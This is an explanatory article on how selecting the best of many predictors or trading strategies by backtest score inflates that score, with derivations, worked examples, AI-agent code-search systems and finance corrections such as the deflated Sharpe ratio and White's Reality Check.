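# Choosing a world model by its record on past data when a powerful search optimizes against that record

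## Predictors, backtests and search

A world model is a program that predicts what will happen. Given a description of the present situation, it returns probabilities for future events or for the results of actions an agent could take. An agent can plan by using these predictions to compare actions without trying each one in the real world. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) defines world models by this use in planning and learning, and cites work on the idea from as early as 1991.

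Some world models are neural networks. Others are ordinary programs written by a language model, a form that has become common. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a system that turns the written rules of a game into Python code, which a planner can run to predict the result of a move. Whether a world model is good depends on the planner. According to *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), the model has to predict at the level of detail at which the planner queries it. A hospital that sets its staffing by the week needs weekly forecasts of admissions, and a model that is excellent on yearly totals may be useless to it. Where only the forecasts matter, and not the actions that depend on them, "predictor" is a simpler term than "world model".

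Programs like these are easy to write, so a developer may have thousands of them and must decide which one to trust, usually by comparing their records on a backtest. A backtest scores a predictor, or a strategy built on one, on past events whose outcomes are known. The word comes from finance, where traders run a strategy over old prices to see what it would have earned. Comparing records works well for a handful of predictors, but when there are thousands, the best record is partly due to luck. An agent that treats that record as an accurate measure of the predictor will expect more from its plans than it gets.

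### The score of a single predictor

Take events with a yes/no outcome. A predictor $h$ receives the information available before the event and returns a probability of "yes". Count it as right when it gave more than half of the probability to the outcome that occurred. Its true accuracy is the chance that it is right about a new event of the same kind:

$$R(h) = \Pr(h \text{ is right about a new event}).$$

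Nobody can observe $R(h)$ directly. A backtest on $n$ past events yields the measured accuracy instead:

$$\hat R_n(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i(h),$$

where $c_i(h)$ is 1 if the predictor was right about event $i$ and 0 if it was wrong. Other scores can take the place of $c_i$, such as the squared error of the probability or the profit from a trade, and the reasoning below carries over to any score that averages over events.

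Suppose the developer settles on $h$ before seeing how it does on the past events, and suppose those events are of the same kind as the future ones. Each $c_i(h)$ then has expected value $R(h)$, and so does their average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat R_n(h)] = R(h).$$

Statisticians call such a score unbiased. It can be too high or too low, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{R(h)(1-R(h))/n}$, but it is not too high on average.

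Suppose an agent has 1,000 resolved yes/no events and a set of predictors, each of which is right 70% of the time on new events. A predictor chosen in advance will be right on 700 of the 1,000 events on average. The standard deviation is about 14.5 events, so its measured accuracy will fall between 67.2% and 72.8% about 95% of the time. A score of 68% or 72% would therefore be unremarkable.

This example assumes that the events are independent of one another and of the same kind as those the agent will meet later. It also assumes that the predictors' errors are independent, so one predictor being wrong about an event doesn't make another more or less likely to be wrong about it. Finally, it assumes that all the predictors exist before any is scored, that none has had access to the outcomes, and that the agent's actions don't affect the events.

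Real data fit none of these assumptions well. Hospital admissions in neighbouring weeks are correlated, so 1,000 weekly counts carry less information than 1,000 coin tosses would. Independence between predictors is the least realistic assumption. If 101 predictors were each right 70% of the time with independent errors, a majority vote among them would be right more than 99.99% of the time. Voting doesn't achieve that accuracy on any hard forecasting problem, because predictors that learn from the same data tend to be wrong about the same events.

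### The score of a winner

A search is any process that generates predictors and keeps those with better scores, such as a sweep through the settings of one model or a team of AI agents writing code. Each predictor it generates and scores is a candidate. The trial count is the number of candidates scored on the same data before the final choice.

Let the search score $k$ candidates, $h_1$ to $h_k$, and let $\hat h$ be the one with the highest measured accuracy. The inflation is the amount by which the winner's backtest score exceeds its true accuracy:

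$$\text{inflation} = \hat R_n(\hat h) - R(\hat h).$$

A case with two candidates and one past event shows where the bias comes from. Suppose each candidate is independently right 70% of the time, and the search keeps one that was right if either was. The winner scores 100% unless both were wrong, which happens with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so its expected score is 91%. Its true accuracy is still 70%. Each candidate's own score is unbiased, but the search introduces bias by using the outcome to choose between them, which favors a candidate that was lucky on that event.

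With more events the luck averages out to some extent, but the direction of the error stays the same. For candidates written before any scoring,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_j \hat R_n(h_j)\Big] \;\ge\; \max_j R(h_j) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[R(\hat h)].$$

The left-hand inequality holds because the top score is at least as high as the score of the truly best candidate, which is right on average. The right-hand inequality holds because no chosen candidate can be truly better than the best one. Expected inflation is therefore never negative. The argument doesn't require equal skill or independent errors, the two most artificial features of the example. Expected inflation is zero only in special cases, such as when one candidate would outscore the rest on every possible sample.

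When candidates differ in skill, a high score is evidence of skill, so the top scorer is often still a good choice, but its score should be adjusted downward. In the 1,000-event example, all candidates are equally good, so every point above 70% is inflation, which amounts to a few percentage points in a large search.

The cleanest remedy is to score the winner again on data that was not used to choose it. Shah and Li (2026), in *Holdout Best-of-N*, study a closely related problem in which a noisy judge scores several answers from a language model and the system returns the one with the highest score. They note that the top score can rise with the number of answers even when all the answers are equally good. With three scores per answer, their method picks a winner on two of them, evaluates it on the third, repeats this for all three possible splits and averages the results. Applied to the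 1,000 events, the method would choose a winner on 999, test it on the one left out, and repeat this for each event. The average is an unbiased estimate of how accurate a winner chosen on 999 events will be.

Shah and Li also prove that if the choice used all the scores in the table, no formula applied to that table can give an exactly unbiased estimate for every possible distribution of scores. One fresh score of the winner removes the bias, but a single right or wrong answer is a very noisy estimate.

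In machine learning, the standard way to get fresh scores is to use a holdout, which is data that developers keep out of fitting and use only to score candidates. Hardt (2015) explains in *The reusable holdout* that a holdout score is a fair estimate only when "the model is independent of the holdout data". His example is a prediction contest in which teams submit a model, see its score on hidden data and submit again. If a team changes its model because of a score, the model then depends on the hidden data, even though nobody on the team has seen any hidden outcomes.

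The same mistake occurs in published work on trading agents. *Evaluating LIM Trading Agents* (2026) points to FinMem, a trading agent whose developers chose the risk setting with the highest cumulative return in the test period. They also reported five repeated runs and a significance test, but these do not by themselves correct the score for the way the setting was chosen.

### Four ways a good backtest can mislead

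Inflation by luck is only one of the reasons why a predictor with a fine record may disappoint.

1. Luck: among many candidates some match the old outcomes by chance, and choosing the highest score favours them.
2. Feedback: when earlier scores shape later candidates, the search can fit the accidents of the test events step by step, and so go further than blind luck would take it.
3. Leakage: the outcomes may reach a candidate by a route other than the reported scores, for example through text written after the event, so that it repeats an answer where it seems to predict one.
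4. Change: the future may differ from the past, or the agent may take an action that nobody took in the past, and the old events then have little bearing on the new ones.

The 1,000-event example assumes away feedback, leakage and change, leaving only luck. In practice all four occur together, and they need different remedies. Using ten times as many past events would considerably reduce the inflation from luck, but it would not reduce leakage, since a candidate that has the answers to 1,000 questions may well have the answers to 10,000.

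Feedback is the hardest of the four to separate from ordinary good practice, because research consists of learning from results. *EVOQUANTLAB* (Yang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that evolves trading signals, points out that once researchers look at backtests repeatedly, the complete history of the search becomes part of the experiment. A record of the final candidate alone is then not enough to interpret its score. *AQuA* (2026), which describes another system for trading research, warns that a search with access to the metric it will report ends up selecting for that metric, given enough iterations. The system therefore returns scores from one fixed slice of the data during the search and keeps a later period untouched.

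Leakage can be unintentional. Health agencies revise their hospital figures for weeks after first publishing them, and *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (Bracher and Funk, 2026) examines a backtest whose candidates had the corrected figures, which no forecaster could have had at the time. The problem of change is most acute in markets, because a trading strategy that works alters the prices it depends on once people invest money in it.

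### Searches run by AI agents

Until recently, people had to write most candidates, which limited the number of trials. Language models have removed that limit. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva et al., 2025) presents Empirical Research Assistance (ERA), a Google system that appeared in *Nature* in May 2026. A language model receives a description of the task, the data and the metric, and writes a program. ERA runs the program and records its score. It then picks an earlier program to improve, favoring programs that scored high but also ones it has seldom revisited, and the language model rewrites that program based on its score. At the end, ERA returns the program with the best score.

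For forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions in the United States, each reported run of this search covered 2,000 programs. On a general time-series forecasting benchmark, ERA ran a separate search of 300 programs for each of 92 datasets, about 27,600 in all. It also searched more than 1,000 programs for a single one that could forecast every dataset. Google Research (2026) reports that its team has been using the system to send weekly forecasts of flu, COVID-19 and RSV (a respiratory virus) to the forecasting hubs of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during the 2025–26 season.

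Kvasiuk, Li and colleagues (2026) apply a similar loop to Bitcoin trading in *MadEvolve*. They had several language models revise trading and forecasting code, scored every version on data from 2024, and held back data from 2025 for a final test. Their five runs scored between 743 and 1,059 candidates each, 4,564 in total. In the run that evolved only the inputs to the forecast, scoring a candidate took about five seconds, so there was little reason to stop early.

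Some designers limit how many candidates a search can score on past data. In *Quant-Arena* (Qian, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), AI models devise a strategy for trading Chinese shares. Each run can score at most five candidates on 2022–2023 data before a single test on 2024, because repeated backtests favour candidates that fit historical noise.

Kvasiuk and colleagues accept that "the loop itself is a multiple testing procedure", that is, a series of trials in which the best result looks better than it is. But they argue that a language model that knows some economics does not propose candidates at random, so its search may be doing research, whereas a blind search would only collect lucky draws. To tell the two apart, they suggest tracking the current winner's score on data outside the search as the number of trials grows. If the search is finding something real, this score and the backtest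 score should both rise. If it is only fitting noise, the backtest score should rise while the outside score stays flat or falls.

The defence is partly right. Better proposals raise the true accuracy of the candidates, and a search that starts from good ideas may well end with a better predictor than one that starts from random ones. But the winner's backtest score is still the highest of several hundred noisy scores, and the search used earlier scores to produce later candidates. The winning score can therefore reflect both a real improvement and a good deal of inflation, and it is impossible to tell from the score alone how much each contributes.

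## How far luck inflates the score of the best of many candidates

The amount luck adds to the winning score depends mainly on how noisy each score is and how many candidates the search tried. In the example with 1,000 events, where every candidate is right 70% of the time, each score has a standard deviation (its standard error) of 1.45 percentage points.

### The best of many equal candidates

Let $N$ be the number of trials and $\sigma$ the standard error of one score. With 1,000 events, the scores closely follow a normal distribution, so candidate $j$ scores $0.7 + \sigma Z_j$, where $Z_j$ is a standard normal variable (mean 0, standard deviation 1). The expected inflation is $\sigma m_N$, where $m_N$ is the expected value of the largest of $N$ such variables.

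The largest is below $z$ only if all $N$ are, which has probability $\Phi(z)^N$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a single one is. Differentiating gives the density of the largest value, and averaging $z$ over that density gives

$$m_N = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z \, N\,\Phi(z)^{N-1}\varphi(z)\,dz,$$

where $\varphi$ is the normal density. The integral has no simple closed form for general $N$, but a computer can evaluate it easily. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a web page that compares ways of doing so, lists 1.54 for ten draws and 2.51 for a hundred. For larger searches, Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, offer the formula $(0.2069 \ln\ln N + 0.942)^4$, which they fitted for up to 100 million draws. It gives 3.24 for a thousand and 4.87 for a million.

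If every candidate is right 70% of the time and chance gives their scores a standard deviation of 1.45 points, the best of 1,000 appears about 74.7% accurate and the best of a million about 77%.

A cruder formula shows how inflation grows with the size of the search. For any $t > 0$,

$$e^{t\,m_N} \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[e^{t \max_j Z_j}\big] \;\le\; \sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tZ_j}\big] \;=\; N e^{t^2/2}.$$

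The first step is Jensen's inequality, which applies because the exponential function is convex. The second holds because the largest of several positive numbers is no larger than their sum. Taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives $m_N \le \ln N/t + t/2$. The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2\ln N}$, so

$$\text{expected inflation} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}.$$

This upper bound is close to the exact value only when $N$ is very large, though people often treat it as exact. Hu and Tang (2026) point out in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that for four candidates the bound gives 1.67 standard errors, while the exact figure is 1.03. The bound is still about 15% too high at 1,000 candidates and about 8% too high at a million.

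*Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) applies the same reasoning to trading. It measures a strategy by its annualized Sharpe ratio, the mean return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of that return. With one year of data, the estimated Sharpe ratio of a worthless strategy has a standard error of about 1, so a trader who tries ten worthless strategies should expect the best to show a ratio of about 1.57. (This figure comes from an approximation meant for large $N$; the exact value is 1.54.) *Backtest overfitting in financial markets* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that searched for the best entry day, holding period and stop-loss rule on randomly generated prices. The best strategy it found had a Sharpe ratio of 1.59 on those prices and −0.18 on new ones.

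Inflation grows slowly with the number of candidates. In the running example, going from a thousand candidates to a million adds only 2.4 points, and using about 2,250 events instead of 1,000 would cancel the increase. By the square-root formula, inflation doubles when the number of candidates rises from $N$ to $N^4$ and halves when the number of events quadruples.

The inflation therefore depends heavily on the number of test events. Hu and Tang ran loops in which a language model rewrote its own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better. The final score exceeded accuracy on held-out items by 13 to 20 points when the loop selected on 16 items, and by 1 to 5 points when it selected on 256. This drop is roughly what we would expect, since sixteen times as many items should cut the standard error to a quarter, although these loops also reacted to earlier scores.

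### A guarantee for any finite set of candidates

The figures above are averages, and a particular search may be luckier than average. A limit that covers nearly all searches starts from Hoeffding's inequality. For one candidate chosen in advance and $n$ independent events,

$$\Pr\big(|\hat R_n(h) - R(h)| \ge \varepsilon\big) \;\le\; 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

The chance that at least one of $N$ candidates is off by this much is no greater than the sum of their separate chances, $2Ne^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. This step is called the union bound. Setting the sum equal to a small probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives

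$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every candidate's score is within $\varepsilon$ of its true accuracy, so the winner's score is too, whichever candidate wins.

For 1,000 events and $\delta$ = 5%, the limit is 4.3 points for a single candidate, 7.3 points for a thousand and 9.4 points for a million. These limits are higher than the average inflation because they allow for unusually lucky searches and hold for candidates of any skill, however correlated their errors. But they require that the events be independent and that the list of candidates be complete before scoring begins. A search that uses earlier scores to choose new candidates violates the second requirement.

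The formula also shows how many candidates a developer can test before a backtest stops being informative. If the developer can tolerate an error of 10 points, the guarantee with 1,000 events holds until $\ln(2N/\delta)$ reaches $2n\varepsilon^2 = 20$, which happens at about 12 million candidates. With 10,000 events, it holds until about $10^{85}$ candidates. The number of candidates the guarantee can cover grows exponentially with the number of events. Inflation stays small while $\ln N$ is small compared with $n$, but it can exceed any fixed tolerance short of the maximum possible error once $\ln N$ is a large enough fraction of $n$.

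Three bytes can encode 16.8 million different programs, so a developer who scored every program of even that length on 1,000 events would lose the 10-point guarantee.

The extreme case is a search over all $2^{1000}$ possible lists of answers to 1,000 yes/no questions. Each candidate uses one list and tosses a coin for any event not on it. One candidate matches all 1,000 past outcomes and scores 100%, but it is right only half the time on new events, so its score is inflated by 50 points. Here $\ln N$ is 693, and the union bound allows an error of 59 points. This candidate's error can't exceed 50 points, so the bound rules out nothing.

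Random guessing would not come close to this result in any feasible number of trials. The best of a million random answer keys would score about 57.7%.

### When candidates differ in skill

Real candidates are not equally good, and a high score is then partly earned. Suppose their true accuracies follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and each score $S$ is the true accuracy $R$ plus independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The scores have variance $\tau^2 + \sigma^2$, and their covariance with true accuracy is $\tau^2$. For two jointly normal variables, the best estimate of one given the other is a straight line whose slope is the covariance divided by the variance, so

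$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid S = s] = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(s-\mu).$$

The fraction, called the shrinkage factor, is the share of a candidate's lead over the average that is likely to persist on new events.

If true accuracy varies around 70% with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the noise is still 1.45 points, the factor is 1/(1 + 2.1), or 0.32. The standard deviation of the scores is $\sqrt{3.1}$, or 1.76 points. The best of a million therefore scores 4.87 × 1.76 = 8.6 points above average, and about 2.8 of those points reflect higher true accuracy.

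| Candidates scored | Winner's score, all equally skilled | Winner's score, skill varies | Winner's true accuracy, skill varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72.2% | 72.7% | 70.9% |
| 100 | 73.6% | 74.4% | 71.4% |
| 1,000 | 74.7% | 75.7% | 71.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 77.1% | 78.6% | 72.8% |

The larger search found a better predictor, but its score was more inflated. Going from a thousand candidates to a million raised the winner's score by 2.9 points and its true accuracy by 0.9 points. The agent is better off with the winner of the larger search, as long as it doesn't plan as though that predictor were 78.6% accurate.

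More events would lead to a better choice and a more accurate score. The best of the million candidates has a true accuracy of about 74.9%, but a search on 1,000 events usually misses it. With 10,000 events, the winner would score about 75.4% and have a true accuracy of about 74.4%.

The same pattern appears with only a few options. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, simulated a choice among three alternatives with noisy value estimates. When all three were equally good, the chosen one's true value was on average 0.85 standard deviations of the noise below its estimate. This shortfall dropped to 0.54 when the true values were one standard deviation apart, and to 0.07 when they were three apart. The chance of choosing the best option rose from 33% to 73% and then 98%. Their original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of an error in the simulation.

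The trial count doesn't appear in the shrinkage formula. A score of 78.6% implies a true accuracy of about 72.8% whether the search tried a thousand candidates or a million, provided that $\mu$, $\tau$ and $\sigma$ are right and the distributions are normal. A developer has to estimate $\tau^2$, for example by taking the variance of all the candidates' scores and subtracting the part due to noise. Hu and Tang did this at each step of their loops. With 16 test items, the winners' measured advantage over the other candidates differed by an average of 5.0 points from their advantage on held-out items, and shrinkage reduced the gap to 0.6 points. But estimates from a single run were imprecise. Mudd et al. (2026) developed a related method in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* and found that it reduced bias more than existing methods in simulations and on real data at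 Meta.

### Heavy-tailed noise

According to the shrinkage formula, a higher score always indicates a better candidate. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) derives the same formula for language models trained against an imperfect measure of quality, and notes that true quality should rise whenever the measure does. In its experiments true quality eventually fell, so either the noise violated the formula's assumptions or something other than noise caused the decline.

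The assumption that extreme luck is very rare matters. If luck is normally distributed, each further step into the tail is much less likely than the one before, so a little extra skill greatly improves a candidate's chance of reaching an extreme score. The same extra skill hardly helps if the distribution has a long tail, because each further step is almost as likely as the last.

In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) study a population in which half the members have skill 1, half have skill 0, and each member's score is skill plus luck. If luck is standard normal, 94% of those scoring above 3 have skill 1, as do 99% of those scoring above 5. If luck follows a Student's t-distribution with one degree of freedom, which has a very long tail, the share is 59% above a score of 3 and only 51% above 30. They prove that for any long-tailed noise the share falls back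 to the original 50% as the threshold rises, so stricter selection on the score then makes the choice worse.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a more general version. If the error has a heavy tail and true value has a sufficiently lighter one, the expected true value of candidates that score above a threshold approaches the average for all candidates as the threshold rises. If true value has no upper limit, and the error is independent of it and has a light enough tail, the expected true value keeps growing as the threshold rises.

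A backtest that counts right and wrong answers is fairly safe from this problem. No single event can contribute more than $1/n$ to the score, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the tail. The normal calculation may even overstate the luck. In *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026) scored three groups of eight classifiers, all more than 95% accurate, using eight separate test items for each classifier. A normal model predicted that the winner's score would be 7.6 to 7.9 percentage points above the best true accuracy, but the actual excess was 2.1 to 2.4 points, because scores that close to 100% have little room to rise.

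Profit has no such ceiling, so one windfall can dominate a strategy's average return. The standard error is then a much weaker guide to how far luck has inflated the winner's score. If the noise is independent and identically distributed but otherwise unknown, the largest possible expected inflation is $\sigma(N-1)/\sqrt{2N-1}$, an older result that Viakhirev and colleagues cite. For 1,000 candidates that is 22 standard errors, compared with 3.24 for normal noise.

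Scoring the survivors on fresh data works for long-tailed noise, as it does for ordinary luck. Denrell and colleagues prove that the share of skilled survivors keeps rising even under such noise if luck is drawn anew in every round of selection, because a candidate that survived by luck has to be lucky again each time.

Extreme values of skill can cause problems too. In Hu and Tang's loops, a few rewrites were disastrous, and the normal formula overstated the scores' reliability. A handful of terrible candidates raises the estimate of $\tau^2$, and therefore the shrinkage factor, even if the candidates near the top barely differ.

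### Candidates with unequal noise

So far every score has had the same standard error. Suppose 1,000 candidates forecast all 1,000 events, while another 1,000 can forecast only 250 of them because the data they need don't exist for the rest. All 2,000 candidates are 70% accurate. The standard error is twice as large in the second group, so its best member appears about 79.4% accurate, compared with 74.7% in the first. The search will almost always choose a candidate from the second group, only because there is less evidence about those candidates.

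Applying the shrinkage formula to each candidate with its own standard error corrects for this. If skill varies by 1 point, a score of 79% on 250 events implies a true accuracy of 71.0%, and a score of 76% on 1,000 events implies 71.9%, so the candidate with the lower score is the better choice. *Regret Minimization with Noisy Observations* (2022) gives a method that can be used when the spread of skill is unknown. The method adjusts each score by an amount that depends only on the noise in that score, then chooses the highest result.

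The trading search by Kvasiuk and colleagues shows how unequal noise can undermine a check for luck. Their check treated each candidate's profit as a random draw centered on the starting strategy's $82,600, with a standard deviation of $17,200 estimated from that same strategy. By the square-root formula, the best of 335 such draws would earn about $141,000. Their evolved strategy earned $1.85 million on the 2024 data, and they concluded that luck could not explain the difference.

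But the calculation assumes that every candidate's profit is as noisy as the starting strategy's, and both profit in dollars and its noise grow with the size of the bets. Making the starting strategy's bets twenty times larger would earn about $1.65 million before any extra trading costs, with no better forecasts, and would also make the noise twenty times larger. The paper's stronger evidence comes from the held-back 2025 data, on which the evolved strategy earned $724,000 and the original earned $47,000. The Sharpe ratio, which doesn't depend on the size of the bets, improved more modestly on those data, by 0.6 to 1.8 across the four runs that optimized profit.

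### Correlated candidates and the effective number of trials

Most searches produce many variations on a few ideas. If all $N$ candidates are copies of one program, they get the same score, and choosing the highest adds no inflation. Real searches fall between this case and full independence. The effective number of trials is the number of independent candidates that would produce the same inflation as the correlated ones.

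A simple model shows how large the difference can be. Let the noise in any two scores have correlation $\rho$, and write candidate $j$'s noise as

$$\sigma\big(\sqrt{\rho}\,C + \sqrt{1-\rho}\,U_j\big),$$

where $C$ is luck shared by all candidates and $U_j$ is luck specific to one, all of them independent standard normal variables. The shared part raises or lowers every score equally, so it has no influence on which candidate wins, and it averages zero. Only the specific part contributes to expected inflation, which becomes $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}\;m_N$.

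If the scores of 1,000 equally skilled candidates have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, the expected inflation of the best score is 2.1 points, compared with 4.7 if the scores were independent. Eight or nine independent candidates would also produce an inflation of 2.1 points. A million candidates with the same correlation would produce only as much inflation as about 42 independent ones.

Scoring all candidates on the same events usually creates some of this correlation, because an easy set of events raises every candidate's score. Viakhirev and colleagues compared eight configurations of one language model on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. When all eight answered the same 64 questions, the winner's score was on average 3.1 points above the true accuracy of the best configuration. When each answered eight questions of its own, 64 in total, the excess was 18.9 points. With an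 eighth as many questions, each score is about 2.8 times as noisy. The excess also grew because the configurations no longer shared their luck, and because the noise was large enough to hide the real differences between them.

The shared luck still has a standard deviation of 1.3 points when the correlation is 0.8, so an easy set of past events can make every candidate look better than it is. Comparing the candidates with one another won't reveal this inflation.

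Correlation also limits what a search can gain. Near-copies of a program tend to have nearly the same true accuracy, so a million of them offer fewer chances of finding something better than a million distinct ideas would. Kvasiuk and colleagues argue that the independent-trials calculation should overstate the luck, because each of their candidates builds on earlier ones. Overlap between candidates does do this, but feedback is a separate effect that works in the opposite direction, and their argument leaves it out.

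Bailey and colleagues suggest estimating the effective number with principal component analysis, which finds how many independent patterns account for most of the variation in the candidates' results. This requires the results of every trial, including the failures. Corrections such as the deflated Sharpe ratio, which lowers a strategy's score according to the size of the search that found it, also require these results.

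## Corrections from finance that count the trials

Price histories are public and a trading rule takes seconds to test, so people in finance ran very large searches long before AI agents could. Finance researchers developed several corrections for the number of trials, which are used for different questions and require different records from the search.

| Method | Question it answers | What it needs |
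|---|---|---|
| Minimum backtest length | How many years of data does a search of this size need? | The number of independent trials, and the Sharpe ratio that would count as a success |
| Deflated Sharpe ratio | Is the winner better than the luckiest of many worthless strategies? | The winner's returns, the trial count, and the spread of all the trials' Sharpe ratios |
| Probability of backtest overfitting | How often does the winner on half of the data fall below the median candidate on the other half? | The returns of every candidate on every date |
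| White's Reality Check and Hansen's refinement | Does any candidate truly beat a benchmark? | The returns of the benchmark and of every candidate on every date |

### Minimum backtest length

With $y$ years of data, a worthless strategy's annualized Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{y}$. The best of $N$ independent worthless strategies should therefore show a ratio of about $K(N)/\sqrt{y}$, where

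$$K(N) = (1-\gamma)\,\Phi^{-1}\!\Big(1-\frac1N\Big) + \gamma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\Big(1-\frac{1}{Ne}\Big)$$

approximates the expected maximum $m_N$ from the previous section. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function and $\gamma \approx 0.577$ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant. Bailey and colleagues set $K(N)/\sqrt{y}$ equal to a target ratio $S$ and solve for the number of years:

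$$y_{\min} = \left(\frac{K(N)}{S}\right)^2 < \frac{2\ln N}{S^2}.$$

With less data than this, we should expect the search to find a strategy with a ratio of $S$ even if no strategy works. For a target of 1, two years of data allow only 7 independent trials and five years allow 45. A thousand trials need 10.6 years and a million need 23.7. A strategy with seven on/off settings has 128 versions, and on one year of data we should expect the best of 128 worthless versions to have a ratio above 2.6.

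A developer can apply the formula before running a search, since it needs no results. It gives only a necessary condition, so the winner from a long enough backtest may still have scored well by luck.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct the winner's score after the search. Their method starts from a test of a single strategy. Let $r$ be its measured Sharpe ratio per observation (per day, for daily returns), $T$ the number of observations, and $\gamma_3$ and $\gamma_4$ the skewness and kurtosis of its returns, which describe their asymmetry and the weight of their tails. The standard error of $r$ is then approximately

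$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1-\gamma_3 r+(\gamma_4-1)\,r^2/4}{T-1}}.$$

To compare the strategy with a benchmark ratio $b$, they compute its probabilistic Sharpe ratio:

$$PSR(b) = \Phi\Big(\frac{r-b}{s}\Big).$$

The fraction is the number of standard errors by which the strategy beats the benchmark, and $s$ adjusts for returns that are not normally distributed. A strategy that earns small profits on most days and occasionally loses a great deal has negative skewness, which enlarges $s$ and moves the value closer to one half if the strategy beats the benchmark.

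The deflated Sharpe ratio uses the same formula, but replaces the benchmark with a bar that depends on the search:

$$SR_0 = \sqrt{V}\,K(N),$$

where $V$ is the variance of the trials' Sharpe ratios. Suppose the annualized ratios have a standard deviation of 0.5. After 100 trials the bar is 0.5 × 2.53, or about 1.27. After 10,000 it is 0.5 × 3.86, or about 1.93.

If the winning strategy has a measured Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over five years of roughly normal returns, the standard error of that ratio is 0.45. The strategy's deflated Sharpe ratio is 0.70 if it was the best of 100 trials and 0.17 if it was the best of 10,000. Researchers usually require 0.95, which would take a measured ratio of 2.00 with 100 trials and 2.67 with 10,000.

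This requirement is stricter than it looks. If 100 candidates are independent and worthless, and the spread of their scores is pure noise, the winner must score 2.53 + 1.64 = 4.17 standard errors above zero to reach 0.95. That happens in about 0.15% of searches. A test that wrongly accepted a winner in 5% of searches would set the threshold at only 3.28 standard errors. The deflated ratio protects strongly against luck but rejects many strategies with a real, moderate edge.

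The spread $V$ also includes real differences in skill. If a search tries some strategies that are certain to lose money, $V$ rises and so does the bar, even though the winner was no luckier.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

In *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) evaluate the selection process rather than the winner's score. They use a procedure called combinatorially symmetric cross-validation to test whether the strategy that scores best on one part of the data at least beats the median candidate on the rest.

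1. Put the returns of all $N$ candidates in a table, with one column per candidate and one row per date.
2. Cut the table by date into an even number $S$ of equal blocks.
3. Choose half of the blocks, and find the candidate with the highest Sharpe ratio on them.
4. Rank all the candidates on the other half, from 1 for the worst to $N$ for the best, and divide the winner's rank by $N+1$ to get its relative rank $\omega$.
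5. Repeat for every possible choice of half the blocks. Sixteen blocks give 12,870 choices.

The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of choices in which $\omega \le 1/2$, meaning the winner did no better than the median on the other half. If past scores carry no information, this share should be around 50%.

Bailey and colleagues tried the method on the 8,800 versions of a monthly trading rule, using 1,000 days of random prices. The best version had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and a test that ignored the search gave less than a 1% chance that its true ratio was below zero. The method gave a 55% probability of overfitting. They then added a real effect to the first days of each month. The best version's ratio rose only slightly, to 1.54, but the probability of overfitting dropped to 13%.

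The method compares candidates only with one another, so a low value does not show that the winner is profitable. A mediocre strategy will keep beating the median if most of the others are terrible. If all the candidates are equally skilled, their ranks are mostly chance, so the value can be high even when the winner is good.

When a search learns from its scores, the table should hold only its final result, not the intermediate steps, according to Bailey and colleagues. One long search by an AI agent then fills a single column, with no others to rank it against. Bailey and colleagues also warn against using the probability of overfitting to choose strategies, since a search would soon overfit that measure too.

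### White's Reality Check and Hansen's refinement

Halbert White's *A Reality Check for Data Snooping* (2000) tests whether the best of many candidates beats a benchmark, such as holding an index fund. Let $\bar d_j$ be the average amount by which candidate $j$'s daily return exceeded the benchmark's over $n$ days. The test statistic is the best of these averages, scaled by the sample size:

$$W = \max_j \sqrt{n}\,\bar d_j.$$

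To find out how large $W$ would be by luck, White resamples the history. A computer draws blocks of consecutive days at random, with replacement, until it has a new history of $n$ days, and uses the same days for every candidate. If $\bar d_j^{\,*}$ is candidate $j$'s average in the new history, the computer records

$$W^* = \max_j \sqrt{n}\,(\bar d_j^{\,*}-\bar d_j).$$

Subtracting $\bar d_j$ removes each candidate's measured advantage, so only noise remains. The p-value is the share of $W^*$ values, over thousands of repetitions, that are at least as large as $W$. It estimates how often luck alone would produce a winner this good.

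This approach doesn't require estimating the effective number of trials. Every candidate is scored on the same resampled days, so $W^*$ reflects the correlations between candidates. For example, a thousand copies of one strategy give the same p-value as a single copy.

But the test treats every candidate as though it were as good as the benchmark. A terrible strategy has no real chance of winning, yet once its average is subtracted, it adds as much noise to $W^*$ as any other. Adding many terrible and volatile strategies can therefore keep the test from detecting a good one. In *A Test for Superior Predictive Ability* (2005), Peter Hansen divides each candidate's average by its standard error, so that volatile strategies don't determine the maximum too often. He also stops subtracting the average of any candidate that lies more than $\sqrt{2\ln\ln n}$ standard errors below the benchmark,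 which is about 2 for 1,000 days. These candidates keep their poor averages in the resampled histories, so they rarely affect the maximum.

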